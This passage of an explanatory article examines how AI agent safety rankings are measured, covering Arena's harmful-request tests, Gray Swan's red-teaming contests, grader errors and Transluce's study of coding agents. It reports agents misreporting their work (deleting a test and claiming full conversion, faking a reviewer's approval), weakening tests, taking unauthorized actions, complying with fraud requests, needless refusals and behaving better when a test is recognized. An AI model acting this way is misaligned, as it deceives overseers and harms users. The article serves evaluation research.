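Sessions also diverge after the first message. A capable agent may get more follow-up work and take more steps, which gives it more chances to overstep. Suppose two agents each have a 0.1% chance of taking an unauthorized action on each tool call. The one that makes 16 calls per session will overstep in 1.6% of sessions, and the one that makes 100 will overstep in 9.5%. The second agent is riskier for the user per session, but it is just as careful on each call. Publishing failures per tool call alongside failures per session would distinguish agents that are less careful from agents that use tools more.

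### Running harmful requests again

Few users of Agent Mode ask for help with a crime, so ordinary sessions contain little evidence of how models respond to such requests. On December 3, 2026, Arena published a separate agent safety ranking, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and selected 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It tested each of 15 open-weight models five times on every request, in an isolated environment without internet access or real accounts. Other AI models then graded whether the agent had actually helped.

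The 15 models complied in about 15% of the 55,125 runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%. With 735 requests, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

When Arena counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of its five runs, the average rose to 28.8%, and the rate for M3.1 Flash rose to 68.3%. 凤凰网科技 presented the increase as a defense that loosens under repeated asking. But nobody was pressing the models during the test, and five attempts give more chances than one even if the model never weakens. If M3.1 Flash had the same 44.2% chance of complying with every request, independently each time, the rate over five runs would be:

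1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ = 94.6%

The actual figure is much lower because the model complied with some requests much more often than others. It never complied with nearly a third of them, and it complied with the rest in about 3.2 of five runs on average. Much of the problem therefore comes from particular requests that the model usually complies with, which a developer can find and work on. The five-run figure is still more relevant to someone worried about determined criminals, who can try again.

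Models complied more often with requests for help with scams (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%), perhaps because a fraudulent message looks much like any other writing task. This test lowers a model's score for helping with fraud, which preference votes tend to reward.

Agents that began by using a tool ended up complying 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. This difference may only reflect whether the model was already going to refuse, since refusing doesn't require a tool, so making agents write text first might not make them safer. More concerning, in 29.5% of cases the model took some action before refusing. That action may have been harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, or it may have been part of the attack. A test that checks only the final answer would count both as clean refusals.

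Arena calls the ranking a preview. It ran all the tests offline, with no human asking follow-up questions, and left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. It plans to test those next in the same way.

A model can also have a low compliance rate because it is overly cautious, or because it tries to help with a cyberattack and fails. To deal with needless refusals, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that credits models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when users try common techniques for getting around refusals. Arena could do something similar with harmless requests on the same subjects from its traffic, such as a bank employee asking how to recognize a scam. To separate caution from incompetence, it could report how often each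 model tried to comply, successfully or not.

### Nonsense questions and factual errors

Arena's staff also write their own tests. BullshitBench, which Peter Gostev published on the site's blog in March 2026, consists of questions with nonsensical premises. A question of this kind might be how many decibels of salt to add to a soup. The test measures whether a model challenges the premise or accepts it and gives a confident, detailed answer. Arena found that rates of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models.

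Most people would notice that "decibels of salt" makes no sense, but a nonsensical premise in an unfamiliar field is hard to spot, and someone who misses it may well vote for the detailed reply. As with refusals, pushback is easy to overdo. A model that challenged every question would get a perfect score on nonsense, so readers also need to know how often the model objects to sensible questions.

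In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that combines preference with the factual accuracy of the answers. This addresses the problem that voters like confident wrong answers. But the leaderboard combines both measures into a single number, so a model could make up for more errors by being more pleasant. Buyers who care about accuracy would do better to look at the accuracy figures separately.

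### Paying people to find failures

Paid contests reward people for finding failures, which voters may not notice or mind. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs such contests on its public site, including one with the UK government's AI Security Institute.

*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Andy Zou, 2025) reports a total of 60,000 policy violations on the site by 50 agents from ten AI laboratories. That is about one violation in every 25 chats, which implies roughly 1.5 million chats. The paper also reports an attack success rate of 100%. This presumably means that attackers eventually succeeded against every agent, since it can't mean that every attempt worked.

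These users were trying to cause violations, so one in 25 is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter. A contest also can't easily rank models, because contestants may concentrate on whichever model pays best or breaks most easily. It is much better at showing that a failure is possible. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so a model can be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has yet tried on it.

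Gray Swan avoids the ranking problem by reusing attacks from the contests in fixed tests, which give every model the same attacks. In late 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 contests, 8.5 million conversations and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. It also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using the same 25 scenarios for all 20 models tested. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

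Arena's agent safety ranking and Gray Swan's tests both use the crowd to supply varied material, but not to do the scoring.

### Safety order and vote order

If voters rewarded safe behavior, the safety rankings should roughly resemble the vote ranking. But only a few models can be compared so far, and the tasks and versions often differ.

Claude Opus 5.5 was among the leaders of the Alignment Index and came fourth in the text votes of mid-November. At its highest setting, it also came second in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of November 22, which ranks 69 agents by task completion, praise and complaints, response to corrections, and reliable use of the command line. The other two leaders of the Alignment Index ranked lower for coding, with GPT-6.1 Sol 13th and Grok 4.7 outside the top 15. The lower ranks of these two models partly reflect their age, because some of the models ahead of them,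 such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out after the Alignment Index.

The open-weight models differ more. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest compliance rate of the 15 models tested, but was 24th in both the text votes and the Coding Index. These results are compatible because many of the models above it are closed ones that the safety test left out. Thinking Machines' first Inkling-Small, the predecessor of the model with the lowest compliance rate, came 68th of 69 in the Coding Index. If the new version is similar, the safest model in the safety test would be close to the bottom of the Coding Index. Its low compliance rate could mean that it is more cautious than its rivals, or less able to carry out a crime.

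These few cases suggest that the two rankings differ, but not by how much. Arena has the data to compare them properly, using the same model versions in both. Even then, a correlation would have to be above about 0.5 with 15 models, or about 0.4 with 27, to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison would also have to account for capability, which tends to raise both kinds of score.

### Errors in automated grading

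At ten minutes each, reading 90,000 sessions would take 15,000 hours, so Arena can hardly judge them by hand. It already uses an AI judge for another measure of agents, and it used AI graders in the December ranking. Such a grader makes two kinds of mistake, missing real failures and flagging sessions where nothing went wrong:

flagged share = s × p + a × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of sessions with a failure, s is the share of those failures the grader catches, and a is the share of clean sessions it flags by mistake. Suppose model A fails in 1% of sessions and model B in 3%, and the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions. The reported failure rates are then 1.8% for A and 3.4% for B, so a threefold difference looks less than twofold. If A also writes vague reports that cause the grader to flag 3% of its clean sessions, A's reported rate rises to 3.8%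 and the order reverses. When failures are rare, nearly all sessions are clean, so false alarms strongly affect the reported rate.

A grader may also favor models from its own family. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the model itself would choose it in 68%. The bias may be smaller for a factual question, such as whether the user had permitted a deletion, but that would need checking. Using graders from several companies and publishing each grader's ranking would show whether the bias affects the results.

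Simple bugs can distort rankings as much as bias. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined two carefully maintained public rankings of agents. In one, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialized one by 13 points on certain airline customer-service tasks. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the grading program, so only about half of its attempts were graded and the rest counted as failures. Grading the remaining attempts by the same rule closed the gap. In another case, a program misread four files without producing an error message, and scores fell by 59 to 82 points.

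Arena's own measures have had problems of this kind. In October 2026 it replaced its rules for detecting failed commands because they had counted correct tests and empty searches as errors and missed some real errors. Many models changed rank. Arena explained the change publicly and promised to release recalculated scores, as Liu recommends. A plausible ranking based on a faulty measure can go uncorrected for months, as this one did from June to October.

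People can check a grader by reading some of the sessions it graded. Flagged sessions are few enough to read, but missed failures are harder to find. If reviewers read 300 unflagged sessions and find no failures, the true rate among unflagged sessions could still be as high as 1%, which is half of a 2% failure rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 sessions. Fixed scenarios are easier to check, and Petrova and Burden compared their AI judge with human judges on their own scenarios. But a model may recognize an artificial scenario as a test and behave better than usual, which is less likely in a real user's session.

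### An outside check on coding agents

In August 2026, two months before the Alignment Index, the research organization Transluce published a similar study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026). Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from its own use of coding agents. AI judges with detailed instructions looked for overselling, which Transluce defined as making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, and monitor evasion, which it defined as weakening tests or reviews without the user's permission. These behaviors overlap with Arena's deceptive completion and unauthorized action.

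In one session, an agent converting a set of software tests to a new format failed to convert one test, deleted it, and reported that it had converted the whole set. Other agents added code to the main version of a program without authorization, or falsely claimed a reviewer's approval. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

The study supports Arena's general finding that current agents sometimes do these things in real work, but it can't confirm Arena's ranking of models. Transluce warned that comparisons between models in its data are unreliable because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A team might, for example, use one model for routine fixes and save another for its hardest problems.

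Arena's random assignment avoids that difficulty, but Transluce is more open. SWE-chat is public, so readers can open an example's full record and judge whether the agent lied. For the Alignment Index, they mostly have to trust Arena's judgment of sessions they can't see. Arena has a good reason not to publish everything, since users' files and conversations may be private. But it could let outside researchers read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, regrade it and publish how often they disagreed with Arena. Nobody has published such an audit of either safety ranking.

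An audit matters more because Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Thousands of strangers produce the result of a vote, but for a safety index Arena itself decides what counts as an unauthorized action, how severe it must be, and which grader to use. Each choice can help one customer and hurt another. There is no evidence that Arena has made these choices to please anyone, and its published finding that leading models delete files without permission did not flatter their makers. But the December ranking, the first to report how often particular agents help with fraud, doesn't include the closed models from which several of Arena's largest customers earn their revenue. Arena's promised test of those models will show whether it is willing to publish equally unflattering figures about them.
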